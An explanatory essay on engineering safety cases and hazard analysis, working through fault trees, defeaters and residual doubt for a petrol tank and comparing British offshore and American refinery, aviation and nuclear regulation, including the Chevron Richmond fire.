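*Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) uses a fault tree for an aircraft's wheel brakes to illustrate the problem. The top event is the loss of all wheel braking without a warning to the crew, and the requirement is that this happens on no more than 1 in 2 million five-hour flights. The aircraft has normal, alternate and emergency brakes.

| Failure | Probability per flight | Label on the tree |
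|---|---|---|
| Normal brakes lose their hydraulic supply | 0.000033 | Budgeted |
| Hydraulic parts of the normal brakes fail | 0.000033 | Budgeted |
| Both control units for the normal brakes fail | 0.00575 × 0.00575 = 0.000033 | Budgeted |
| Both control units lose electrical power | 0.0000001 | Historical data |
| Alternate brakes fail | 0.005 | Budgeted |
| Emergency brakes fail | 1 | No credit taken |
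| Crew get no warning | 1 | No credit taken |

Any one of the first four failures disables the normal brakes, so the probability of losing them is the sum of the four probabilities, about 0.0001. Multiplying this by 0.005 for the alternate brakes gives 1 in 2 million, which is just what the requirement allows.

The budgeted figures are targets for the parts, and the designers chose them so that the result would match the requirement. Only the figure for electrical power comes from experience. The tree therefore shows how reliable the parts of the brakes need to be, and somebody still has to show that they are. However, the analysts gave no credit for the emergency brakes or the warning, so the true risk could be much lower than the calculated figure.

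Multiplying the control units' failure probabilities is right only if the units fail independently. If just 1% of one unit's failures also disabled the other, the aircraft would lose its brakes on about 1 in 1.3 million flights and miss the requirement. According to a note on the tree, the design needs two units to stay within budget, but the tree includes no evidence that they fail independently.

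An aviation engineer might read the tree correctly without help, because a wheel-brake system is the worked example in ARP 4761, the industry's guide to safety assessment (*A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*). Older safety cases often relied on readers in the same way. According to *Safety Case Development*, they frequently contained a convincing argument, but readers had to find it themselves, and only a few key people knew the assumptions behind the design. That knowledge is lost when those people leave. Kelly proposes stating the assumptions and judgements in the evidence explicitly and arguing for them.

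### Building the tank's case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the tank is safe enough to store petrol at this depot". The author then adds context to give the claim a definite meaning. Kelly points out that almost any system, such as a house brick, can be unsafe if people misuse it. For the tank, the context would include the drawing that identifies it, the 100 fills a year, the number of operators on shift and the depot's limit of 0.00005 fatal fires a year from overflows.

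Next, the author decides how to argue for the top claim and divides it into subclaims. The most common approach is to argue that the company has found the hazards and controlled each one. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends repeating these steps for every subclaim until some evidence supports it directly. A first version of the tank's case might look like this:

- The tank is safe enough to store petrol at this depot
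  - Reasoning: the depot knows the tank's hazards and controls each of them
  - The depot has identified the hazards
    - Evidence: HAZOP records
  - Overflows cause fewer than 0.00005 fatal fires a year
    - Evidence: fault tree and event tree
    - The failure rates in the fault tree are right for this tank
      - Evidence: records of alarm tests, trip tests and operator drills
  - The depot controls the other hazards, such as a blocked vent or a corroded floor
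    - Evidence: a separate analysis of each

The test records support some of the figures at the bottom of the fault tree much better than others. If operators close the valve in time in 36 drills out of 36, the depot can be 95% confident that they fail no more than 8% of the time. To be equally confident that the trip fails no more than 1 time in 100, the depot would need about 300 tests without a failure. Testing one trip once a year would take 300 years, so the author has to use records from other trips and argue that they are similar enough.

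The author would soon find that the shared inlet valve could cause a fatal fire about once in 670 years by sticking open. No argument can make that acceptable under the depot's limit, so the depot has to change the tank. Suppose it gives the trip its own valve. A stuck inlet valve then causes an overflow only when the trip also fails. If the inlet valve sticks open once in 100 years, this adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.000015 fatal fires a year. Failures of the level control add another 0.000015, so the total is 0.00003 a year if the alarm and the trip are otherwise independent.

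It is much cheaper to discover such a problem before building anything. Kelly recounts how BNFL, a British nuclear company, designed a plant at Sellafield more or less separately from its safety case. The safety department found serious hazards in the first proposal and further problems in its replacement. BNFL reached an acceptable design only after making the safety case part of the design requirements. Several standards now call for an early version of the safety case that states what the company intends to argue and what evidence it expects to have.

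### Two notations for the argument

Authors can write all this as ordinary text, but long arguments are hard to follow that way. Kelly reproduces a passage from a real safety case that refers the reader to sections of two other documents and identifies the danger only as "hazard 17". Many authors therefore draw the argument as a diagram, using one of two common notations.

The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. Its users call claims "goals", reasoning "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and draw each in a box of a different shape. Arrows run from the top claim down to the evidence, and boxes at the side hold context, assumptions and justifications. The London consultancy Adelard developed claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), in which the arrows run up from the evidence to the claim. Either notation could show the tank's safety case.

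The more important difference is how much explanation each notation requires. Rushby (2015) notes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that GSN lets writers connect a claim to its subclaims without explaining the step. (An assurance case is like a safety case, but its top claim can be about something other than safety.) Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, worries that readers will then supply different explanations. CAE requires an explanation for each such step, and its users tend to write longer explanations than GSN users do.

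An example from the GSN standard shows how easily an author can pass over a difficult step. The diagram presents an argument that a control system is safe because its designers have dealt with each identified hazard, and a fault tree supports the figure for one of them. The claim that the designers have identified all the hazards appears at the side as an assumption, with no evidence. This would be a large assumption for a real plant, given how many scenarios the HAZOP teams in the separator study missed.

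In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) say that the writer of a safety case should treat such an assumption as a claim that needs its own evidence. They want the subclaims to guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. "The depot controls every hazard on the list" guarantees that the tank is safe only when combined with "the list is complete", so the writer has to add that second claim and defend it.

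### Claims that the techniques leave unsupported

Applying this rule to the tank brings out four claims that the HAZOP, the fault tree and the test records do not establish:

| Claim | What the techniques provide | What the author still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete enough | A record of what the HAZOP team discussed | Why the team is unlikely to have missed a serious hazard, and what a second method or a study of past accidents added |
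| The alarm and the trip fail independently | A calculation that includes the shared causes the analyst thought of | That somebody has looked for others, such as a shared power supply |
| People run the depot as the analysts assumed | Failure rates that hold if technicians do the yearly tests and leave the trip switched on | Maintenance logs, staffing records and a record of every time somebody switched off the trip |
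| The remaining risk is justified | A frequency to compare with the limit | Who chose the limit and why, and why the depot rejected further safety measures |

Hawkins works through the first and third of these for an invented insulin pump. The hazard log lists dangerously low or high blood sugar and infection, but omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which some patients had with earlier pumps. The developers add allergy and then have to explain why nothing else is missing. They describe how qualified people searched for hazards, and they set up a way for users to report new ones. They also plan audits to check that patients use the pump as the guide instructs, because the safety claim covers only that use.

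This is close to the best anyone can do, but it is weaker evidence than a test of the pump. A careful search by qualified people makes a missed hazard less likely but doesn't rule one out. Kelly says that engineers generally regard arguments from good procedure as weaker than arguments about the product itself. The safety case is still more informative than a bare hazard log, because a reviewer who thinks the search was poor can see that the top claim depends on that search.

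### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a record of the alarm and the trip failing on the same day. Others weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if operators knew about the 36 drills in advance, the drill results are weak evidence of how they would respond at four in the morning.

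*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the search for defeaters, which are weaknesses in the argument, from techniques such as fault trees, which look for causes of an accident. The two can overlap. For example, a calibration error can cause overflows and is also a reason to doubt a calculation that leaves it out.

Some evidence suggests that searching for defeaters is worthwhile. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One said that a team that had already written several safety cases for a product found about 25 new problems when it first looked for defeaters, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers recruited people they knew, but the team is unlikely to have found so many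 problems by chance.

The interviewees also said it is hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. An FMEA team can stop when it reaches the end of the parts list, but there is no list of possible doubts. Hawkins advises authors to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the argument. This is sensible, but it means that a search for defeaters, like a HAZOP, can miss a problem because nobody thought of it.

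### Resolving the calibration defeater

Suppose a reviewer notices that the same technician calibrates the sensors for both the alarm and the trip with one instrument. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) divides a defeater into what is wrong, where it affects the case and why it matters. Here, the shared calibration is what is wrong, and it affects the claim that the alarm and the trip are independent. It matters because a 0.005 chance of a shared calibration error raises the estimate from 0.00003 to 0.00011 fatal fires a year, more than twice the limit.

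Hawkins lists five ways to respond to a defeater: showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence in the doubtful point, showing that people will operate the system in a way that avoids the problem, and monitoring the system for signs of the problem.

The depot's manager might first try to show that the reviewer is mistaken, by producing certificates that both sensors have passed their calibration every year. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely such evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, with E for the evidence and C for the claim, is:

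(P(E if C is true) − P(E if C is false)) ÷ (P(E if C is true) + P(E if C is false))

The result is 1 for evidence that could appear only if the claim were true and 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way. If the technician adjusts a sensor to match a faulty instrument, the sensor will pass a check against that instrument. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, so the certificates score about 0. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers into the formula, but the question is useful even without them.

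The depot therefore has two technicians calibrate the sensors with different instruments, which it estimates will halve the chance of a shared error. That reduction is not enough, so after each calibration an operator lowers a tape into the tank and compares the depth of the petrol with both readings. If the tape agrees with a good sensor 98% of the time and with a badly set one 10% of the time, agreement has a score of (0.98 − 0.10) ÷ (0.98 + 0.10), or 0.81.

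The 10% needs evidence too. A supervisor secretly sets sensors to read too low on 20 occasions, with the tank out of use, and the operators notice every time. The depot can then be 95% confident that the check catches at least 86% of errors. Using this cautious figure, the estimates are:

| Arrangement | Chance of an undetected shared error | Fatal fires a year | Within the limit of 0.00005? |
|---|---|---|---|
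| One technician and one instrument | 0.005 | 0.00011 | No |
| Two technicians and two instruments | 0.0025 | 0.00007 | No |
| The same, with the tape check | 0.00035 | 0.000036 | Yes |

An operator could still skip the tape check on a wet night, so the depot has to keep signed records and have somebody audit them. Under Gohar and colleagues' proposal, the depot would also record the episode on a card, including who raised the defeater, how the depot resolved it, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. They have tried these cards on only two systems, but without such a record, a manager looking for savings ten years from now might scrap the tape check because its results always match the sensors'.

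### Residual doubt

The original 0.005 is still a guess. The tank would stay within its limit if the true figure were three times as high, but not four times. Bloomfield and Rushby call this uncertainty a residual doubt and accept that every case has some. They require the people responsible to know about each doubt, examine it and make a conscious decision about it.

The depot can also watch for signs that the guess was wrong. If its owner has 500 similar tanks and calibrates their sensors once a year, the guess of 0.0025 implies one or two shared errors a year across the company, most of which the tape checks should catch. If the checks find five in a year, the true rate may be high enough to put the tanks over the limit, and the owner should reassess the risk.

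*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists three kinds of residual doubt that Bloomfield and Rushby identified. One kind, which includes the doubt about the 0.005, concerns the quality of the evidence. Another concerns the logic of the argument, and the third concerns a step that is logically valid but does not hold where people use the system.

Small doubts about individual claims can add up. If an argument depends on 20 independent claims all being true, and its author is 95% sure of each, it deserves only about 36% confidence. Real cases can be far larger, and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage has 506 elements. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance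 Arguments* and got implausible results from nine. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, only two had used such a method on a real system, and 13 had a low opinion of these methods.

Supporters of safety cases ask the analyst to justify every figure in a fault tree, but they have no reliable way to measure the strength of their own arguments, so in practice someone reads the case and decides whether it is good enough.

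### Review and updating

All 19 interviewees had used review to gain confidence in a case, although one thought engineers rely on it too heavily. Hawkins wants some reviewers to come from outside the team that wrote the case, because they may know about accidents elsewhere and are more likely to notice assumptions the team never wrote down. Outsiders can also help address the common criticism that people who write safety cases look mainly for evidence that their system is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests that reviewers should estimate the remaining risk before they read the developer's estimate.

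Bloomfield and Rushby also propose asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. This should be easier than writing the safety case, because the team needs only one serious defeater. For the tank, the team might look for a day when the trip was switched off during a delivery.

The safety case also has to stay true after the tank goes into service. Hawkins would have the company check it after any change to the system or its operation, after any event that contradicts it, and at regular intervals. If the supplier installs a faster pump, for example, operators will have less time to respond to the alarm, and the drills with the old pump will no longer support the 8% failure rate. The depot might have to fill the tank more slowly until operators have done new drills. Somebody should also update the fault tree, and a clear safety case helps by showing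 which claims depend on the pump's speed.

### Whether the techniques and the safety case solve different problems

In the online discussion, someone replied to the oil and gas engineer that the techniques and safety cases address different problems. The tank example partly supports this view. The HAZOP produced a list and the fault tree produced a frequency, but neither result is a reason to accept the next delivery of petrol. The safety case explains why the findings, despite their gaps, justify accepting it.

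Supporters also say that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the duty holder. Kelly describes how operators used to claim that a plant was safe because it met the regulator's detailed rules, and how safety cases made them responsible for arguing that it was safe. This is true of the regulations Kelly discusses, but the burden comes from the law, not from the form of the document. British employers have to justify rejecting a safety measure even when they don't have to write a safety case.

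Graydon and Holloway see a smaller difference. A company that uses the safety-case approach takes ownership of its risks, sets up a safety management system, assesses the hazards, and chooses and installs controls. Companies that use other approaches to system safety do much the same. The main difference, they say, is that a safety case documents the hazards, the controls and the adequacy of the controls. A HAZOP worksheet already lists hazards and controls, and the team is supposed to decide whether the controls are enough. The safety case adds a full argument for why they are enough.

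A thorough risk assessment can also contain much of this argument, including checks on the results and a verdict on the risk. Kelly's outline of a safety case report includes a section on risk assessment, which compares the remaining risk with the accepted criteria and may argue that it is as low as reasonably practicable. If the depot's risk assessment included the reasons for the second valve, the tape check and the choice of limit, it would be hard to say what a separate safety case should add. Kelly also warns that a company whose "Safety Case" document contains no convincing argument does not have a safety case.

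Sometimes a system is very safe even though nobody has written down the argument for its safety. DO-178C, the standard guidelines for airliner software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but does not explain why meeting them is enough. Rushby compares writing such a standard to building a generic safety case, in which the argument influences the committee's discussions but is not written down. When he reviewed the record in 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, except where the requirements were wrong. He thought this record would be less relevant to new kinds of aircraft system, but it is good evidence that an industry with long experience of similar systems can do without a written argument for each one.

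The boundary between a risk assessment and a safety case therefore depends on how much justification the document contains. A more practical difference is how each handles missing justification. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author who cannot yet defend a step should add a claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it without evidence, so that everyone can see the gap. By contrast, an analyst who never thinks about the calibration instrument can produce a fault tree that looks finished. A risk assessor could also mark gaps this way. If the assessor did so for all four of the tank's unsupported claims and then filled the gaps, the assessment would be a safety case, even if the depot didn't call it one.

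## Safety regulation with and without safety cases

Some regulators make companies submit a safety case, while others make them carry out hazard analyses and follow detailed rules. If risk-assessment techniques can replace a safety case, plants regulated through analyses and rules should be about as safe as plants with safety cases. Accident counts are a poor test of this. It is easier to compare who decides that a plant is safe enough under each system, and whether anyone has to write down why.

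### The British offshore regime

After Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required a safety case for every offshore oil and gas installation. The regulations took effect in May 1993. From December 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case.

The operator must show that it has an adequate system for managing safety and that it has reduced, or will reduce, the risk of major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable. A safety case must include a risk assessment, so companies cannot choose between the two. Many companies had outside contractors calculate the risks and wrote the rest of the safety case themselves.

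According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), inspectors sent companies a written note about each serious concern, and HSE would not accept a safety case until the company had dealt with the most serious notes. By March 1995, HSE had issued 588 notes at the two most serious levels. In a small sample of notes, about 45% concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15% management.

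Some of the resulting changes were substantial. The operator of a floating platform replaced six mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig had to redo much of its hazard identification after HSE found fundamental flaws in its risk calculations. Another owner could not show that the risks on its rig were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

However, only about 10% of the sampled notes led to a tangible improvement. The rest led companies to clarify their argument or send more information. The 10% figure probably understates the effect of the reviews, because companies also fixed problems before submitting a case they knew HSE would examine. HSE thought this indirect effect might be larger, but had no easy way to measure it.

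The regulations were meant to make companies responsible for judging their own safety, but many offshore workers did not realise this. Of the 1,102 who answered a survey, almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and over a fifth thought HSE wrote it.

### Three American regimes

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued the process safety management standard (PSM) in 1992. It covers American plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, including refineries. Companies must analyse the hazards of each process with HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees or a similar method, and update the analysis at least every five years. They must also maintain their equipment and review changes to the plant.

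The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) pointed out in *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013) that PSM sets no level to which companies must reduce risk and does not require them to submit their safety programmes for review. In effect, a company that keeps running its plant is judging it safe enough. Its reasons may be somewhere in its hazard analyses and maintenance files, but nobody has to put them together. CSB's chairperson, Rafael Moure-Eraso, said that companies have a "default right to operate" and face penalties only after an accident or something else draws a regulator's attention (CSB, 2014).

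Civil aviation also has no general requirement for a safety case, but the regulator makes the final judgement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of airliner after the manufacturer has shown that the design complies with the airworthiness rules. One rule requires any failure that would prevent a safe landing to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

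Manufacturers commonly follow the ARP 4761 guide to show that they meet this rule. They list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail, rate how bad each failure would be and set a target for its probability. They then check the design against the targets using fault trees, FMEA and a search for common causes of failure. The results show that the aircraft meets the rules but, as with the DO-178C software guidelines, the reasons why meeting them is enough remain mostly with the people who wrote them.

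The results of a risk assessment are only as good as its assumptions. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing their noses down. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. If Boeing had been required to write a safety case, it would probably have had to defend that assumption, although it might have done so badly and still won approval.

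Nuclear licensing is much closer to a safety-case regime. A company that wants to run a reactor sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would respond to a prescribed set of accidents. NRC staff write their own evaluation, and the NRC grants a licence only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public. For new designs, the company must also carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which can reveal combinations of failures that the prescribed accidents leave out. A low calculated accident frequency is not enough to get a licence, because the plant must also meet the NRC's other requirements.

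In a presentation to the CSB's board, staff counted nuclear regulation as an American example of the safety-case approach (CSB, 2014). That seems fair, since the company has to explain why its reactor is safe and a regulator has to accept the explanation before the reactor can run.

| Regime | Who makes the overall judgement | Where the reasoning is |
|---|---|---|
| British offshore | The operator argues that the installation is safe, and HSE decides whether to accept the case | The safety case |
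| American PSM | The company, by running the plant | Spread across hazard analyses and other company records |
| American civil aviation | The FAA, by certifying the aircraft | Partly in the manufacturer's assessments and partly behind the rules |
| American nuclear | The NRC, by granting a licence | The company's safety analysis report and the NRC's evaluation |

PSM is the best test of whether risk-assessment techniques are enough without a safety case, because nobody outside the company has to accept the overall result.

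### The fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery

On 6 August 2012, a steel pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped without serious injury. The cloud caught fire and sent smoke across the area, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment.

The pipe burst because sulphur compounds in hot crude oil had corroded and thinned its wall. This process, called sulfidation corrosion, is a known problem at every refinery that handles crude oil. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2013), a draft report on how California regulated its refineries, recounts that Chevron's employees and technical reports had repeatedly recommended replacing the pipe with a more resistant metal. In 2006 the company replaced only a small section and left the part that later burst.

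Chevron had done the hazard analysis that the law required. The team did not identify sulfidation corrosion. It listed safeguards against corrosion in general but did not properly examine whether they worked, and California's version of PSM did not require it to. After the fire, no regulator cited Chevron for failing to evaluate its safeguards.

Other regulators had a chance to notice the problem. Chevron had to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). But its 2011 filing gave only brief facts about each hazard analysis, such as its date, technique and main hazards, and one paragraph on accident prevention in general. The EPA's regional office had four full-time and two part-time inspectors for about 1,100 sites. They tried to visit each refinery every three years, and spent two or three days on a single process.

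Contra Costa County had five engineers for about 45 sites, and only two of them had worked at a refinery. The county audited Chevron in 2011, but CSB found no mention of sulfidation corrosion in the audit. The engineers could suggest improvements beyond the legal minimum, but told CSB that they seldom did.

The fire is strong evidence against relying on a hazard analysis that nobody outside the company has to review and that need not show whether the safeguards work. It is weaker evidence against risk-assessment techniques in general, because a good damage review or a careful LOPA might have led Chevron to replace the pipe. A safety case might have failed too. Chevron's own specialists had already warned the company, and managers who could disregard that warning could also have left it out of a safety case. An outside reviewer would have needed enough time and knowledge of refineries to ask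 about the pipe.

### From a safety case to a "comprehensive" hazard analysis

The December 2013 draft recommended that California adopt a regime like those in Britain, Australia and Norway. Each refinery would write a "case for safety" that analysed its major hazards and showed that the refinery had reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Competent regulators would review the case and require any necessary changes before accepting it.

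The CSB's board refused to approve the draft in January 2014. Moure-Eraso was the only one of three members to vote for it (Rogers, 2014, in *Richmond*). Beth Rosenberg wanted remedies that would work sooner, and Mark Griffon wanted more study and more on how to strengthen regulators' existing powers. An adviser at the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, said safety cases would add complexity without guaranteed benefits. Some labour representatives also worried that the plan was impractical and would draw effort away from simpler reforms, such as larger fines. Many of the more than 150 people at the meeting held signs supporting safety cases.

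CSB staff travelled to Britain to study its regime. Their revised draft, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), still recommended a safety-case regime, but now as a supplement to PSM. The board unanimously approved the final version in November 2014.

Press reports gave different impressions of what the board had approved. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014) said CSB had again recommended a safety-case regime. Safety+Health's *CSB recommends stricter regulations for California refineries* said CSB had reaffirmed its support for safety cases, but listed a comprehensive hazard analysis among CSB's actual recommendations.

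The final text of recommendation R21, in CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, does not mention safety cases and asks California to strengthen its existing PSM rules. The report did praise safety cases, which explains the confusion about what CSB recommended. *US Chemical Safety Board report discusses safety case regulatory approach* (Holloway, 2014), by a NASA engineer, quotes a passage in which CSB described the benefits of the safety-case regime and hoped to promote a "broader national dialogue" about it.

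California's new refinery rules took effect in October 2017. They went well beyond the old ones, but left out much of the outside scrutiny that CSB had wanted:

| | Draft of December 2013 | Final recommendation | California's 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | A case for safety | A comprehensive process hazard analysis | A process hazard analysis, with separate analyses of safeguards, damage to equipment and other topics |
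| How far to reduce risk | As low as reasonably practicable | The same, "or similar" | To the greatest extent feasible |
| Review by the regulator | Before the regulator accepts the case | Required, with no mention of acceptance | Not required, but the regulator can ask for the analysis |
| Information for the public | A summary of the safety case | A summary of the hazard analysis | No new reporting requirement |

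In 2021 the CSB closed recommendation R21 as an "acceptable alternative action". It reasoned that the regulator could already inspect refineries and that the public could already get safety information. But regulators could also inspect the Richmond refinery before the fire, and they had too few people to do it well.

Dropping the requirement for the document to be accepted seems to have mattered more than changing its name. A refinery would still have explained in its comprehensive hazard analysis why its safeguards were good enough, as it would in a safety case. But a refinery that had written a poor analysis could have kept operating until somebody noticed.

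### Making a hazard analysis explain its safeguards

In April 2013, eight months before it published the draft, CSB proposed putting part of a safety case's argument into a hazard analysis. In recommendation R12, it asked California to make refineries document the methods, reasoning and conclusions behind any claim that a safeguard will be effective, using an established method such as LOPA. CSB's *Chevron Refinery Fire* lists the same request to the city of Richmond and Contra Costa County.

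Under R12, the petrol depot would have to explain why it expects the alarm and the trip to work, instead of just listing them in its HAZOP row.

California adopted R12 in some detail. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* for this recommendation, a refinery must write a safeguard protection analysis for every scenario that could lead to a major incident. The analysts must assess each safeguard separately and then all of them together. Safeguards they count as independent layers must be independent of one another and of whatever starts the accident. The analysts must use the site's own failure rates if it has them, and industry figures otherwise. They must finish within six months after the main hazard analysis.

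Applying these rules would have revealed the tank's shared inlet valve. The rules would also require the depot to estimate the operators' failure rate from its own drill records, if it had enough of them.

However, a safeguard analysis starts from the scenarios the hazard analysis team has found, so it does not show that the team found all the serious ones. California partly fills this gap by requiring refineries to review how corrosion and other processes could damage their equipment, the review Chevron most needed. It also requires them to consider more effective safety measures, which provides some of the reasoning about whether the remaining risk is justified.

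A refinery that did all of this well would have answered most of the questions a safety case for the tank has to answer. But the answers would be spread across several documents, and no single author would have to argue that together they show the refinery is safe enough. If one analysis assumed that inspectors checked a pipe every year and another showed that they had stopped, the conflict might go unnoticed. A safety case's author might miss it too, but has a reason to look for it.

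CSB closed R12 in 2018, satisfied that California had done what it asked. The closure is good evidence that a regulator can write a demand for justification into a hazard-analysis rule. It does not show how well refineries have met the demand, because a company can fill in a LOPA table as mechanically as it can write a safety case. The poor LOPA studies that HSE collected after the Buncefield explosion show that LOPA can be done badly.

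### The evidence that safety cases reduce risk

HSE's best early evidence came from the safety cases of 13 offshore installations, which included risk estimates before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

These are the companies' own calculations, and the starting figure looks suspiciously high. The installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if the rest of the industry were equally dangerous, offshore work would have killed about 50 people a year on average. That is equivalent to a Piper Alpha disaster every three or four years, far worse than the industry's actual record. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the estimates were too pessimistic. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison,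 which is reasonable if the analysts made the same errors both times.

The companies were also improving their platforms for other reasons, including commercial plans that drove some of the work on the three old platforms. HSE said the safety-case regulations were unlikely to be the only cause of the reduction.

In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature for HSE on the British regime. Most of the review's conclusions are about the benefits and disadvantages that people in the industry perceived. It found good support for the view that the regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. Views on whether safety culture had improved were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

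A later review by the UK government also relied on surveys and interviews. Most respondents agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to manage major hazards offshore, and the review concluded that the regime was still "fit for purpose". The respondents were companies, safety representatives and inspectors, who know the regime well, but most of them have not worked under a different one. They may also be reluctant to conclude that years of their own work made little difference.

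By the end of 1995, companies had spent or committed an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion because of the safety-case regulations. Before the regulations came in, HSE's economists had expected most of the benefit to come from fewer ordinary accidents, with a smaller share from preventing disasters. In the first two years, companies could quantify only small savings, although all of them said the regulations had other benefits they could not quantify.

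### Leveson and Wilkinson on accident rates

Nancy Leveson, who invented STPA and thinks that safety cases encourage biased reasoning, wrote in a paper on safety cases and regulation that some industries with safety cases "have experienced much higher accident rates". She gave offshore oil and gas as an example. If safety cases caused the higher rates, that would be a strong reason to get rid of them.

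Peter Wilkinson reviewed Leveson's paper under the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and found no support for the claim. Leveson had given no source for it, and Wilkinson wrote that published figures for the North Sea did not support it. He also thought she had given too little weight to Vectra's favourable findings.

Wilkinson was not neutral, because he had helped develop the British offshore regime at HSE and had been the main architect of Australia's offshore safety regulator. But he was right that a claim about accident rates needs figures. His own evidence was also limited. The British figures he cited began only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case regulations took effect, so they could not show whether the regulations had made a difference at the start.

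Even if Leveson's claim were true, it would be weak evidence against safety cases. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation, and Britain introduced safety cases there because of a disaster, so a high accident rate wouldn't show that safety cases cause accidents. Leveson also compared safety cases with the US Navy's programme for nuclear submarines. Wilkinson objected that the Navy runs a few classes of similar vessels, while offshore companies run many kinds of rig and platform, often with unique designs. That makes detailed common rules much easier to write for the Navy.

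Wilkinson and Leveson agreed on one important point, which is that there have been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work.

### Why comparing regimes settles so little

A simple comparison of accidents before and after 1993 can't isolate the effect of safety cases, because other things also changed after Piper Alpha. Companies fitted emergency valves to pipelines, redesigned platforms and faced new rules on fire and explosion. The disaster also frightened managers into acting. An estimate for HSE put the industry's spending in response to the disaster and Cullen's report at £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion by the end of 1995, and only about half of that was due to the safety-case regulations.

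The companies that made the changes could not separate the causes either. In a survey of 21 companies for HSE, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 named Cullen's report as the main influence. But the report had recommended the regulations, so some companies were probably preparing for them before they became law.

HSE had similar trouble measuring the effect of a narrower change. In 1996 it began requiring independent experts to verify the safety-critical parts of an installation, replacing an older system of certificates. Researchers tried to estimate what would have happened if the certificates had continued, but HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* reports that they could not isolate the effect of the change. If researchers cannot do this for one requirement in one industry, they are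 unlikely to manage it for a whole system of regulation.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems but adds others. British offshore inspectors and Californian refinery inspectors differ in many ways besides whether they read safety cases. In 2012, California's process safety management inspectors earned on average 46% less than the refinery staff they dealt with, which made it hard to recruit people who knew refineries well. If Britain had fewer accidents, the reason might be better inspectors rather than safety cases.

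Companies also use their methods abroad. Of the 16 oil and gas operators surveyed for HSE, 15 said the British regulations had benefited their overseas operations, and three large companies applied a safety-case approach worldwide. A comparison with countries that do not require safety cases would therefore include some plants that have them anyway, and would tend to understate their effect.

Major accidents are also too rare for small differences to show up. If a country has 100 refineries, and each has a major accident once in 100 years on average, it should expect ten such accidents in a decade. If a new law halved the risk, there might be five in the next decade, but there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer even if the law had done nothing. Minor injuries are common enough to measure, but Wilkinson points out that they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

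A more useful study might give the same inspectors a safety case for some plants and an ordinary hazard analysis for others, and count the serious problems they found. HSE's notes to offshore companies show that such problems can be counted, but not how many of them the inspectors would have found by reading a good hazard analysis with equal care.

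## The case for replacing safety cases with hazard analysis

Accident figures cannot show whether safety cases work, so much of the dispute is about how writing one affects the writer. Nancy Leveson thinks somebody whose job is to argue that a system is safe will usually succeed, even if the system is dangerous. She would rather companies look for ways the system could hurt people.

Leveson came to this view after advising the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending safety cases as the remedy. She read everything she could find about them and published her paper in 2011. Wilkinson did not think she was trying to show that safety cases are useless to regulators. Leveson later described the paper as opposing the adoption of a safety-case regime in the United States, but her argument about bias would count against safety cases anywhere.

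### How arguing for safety can mislead people

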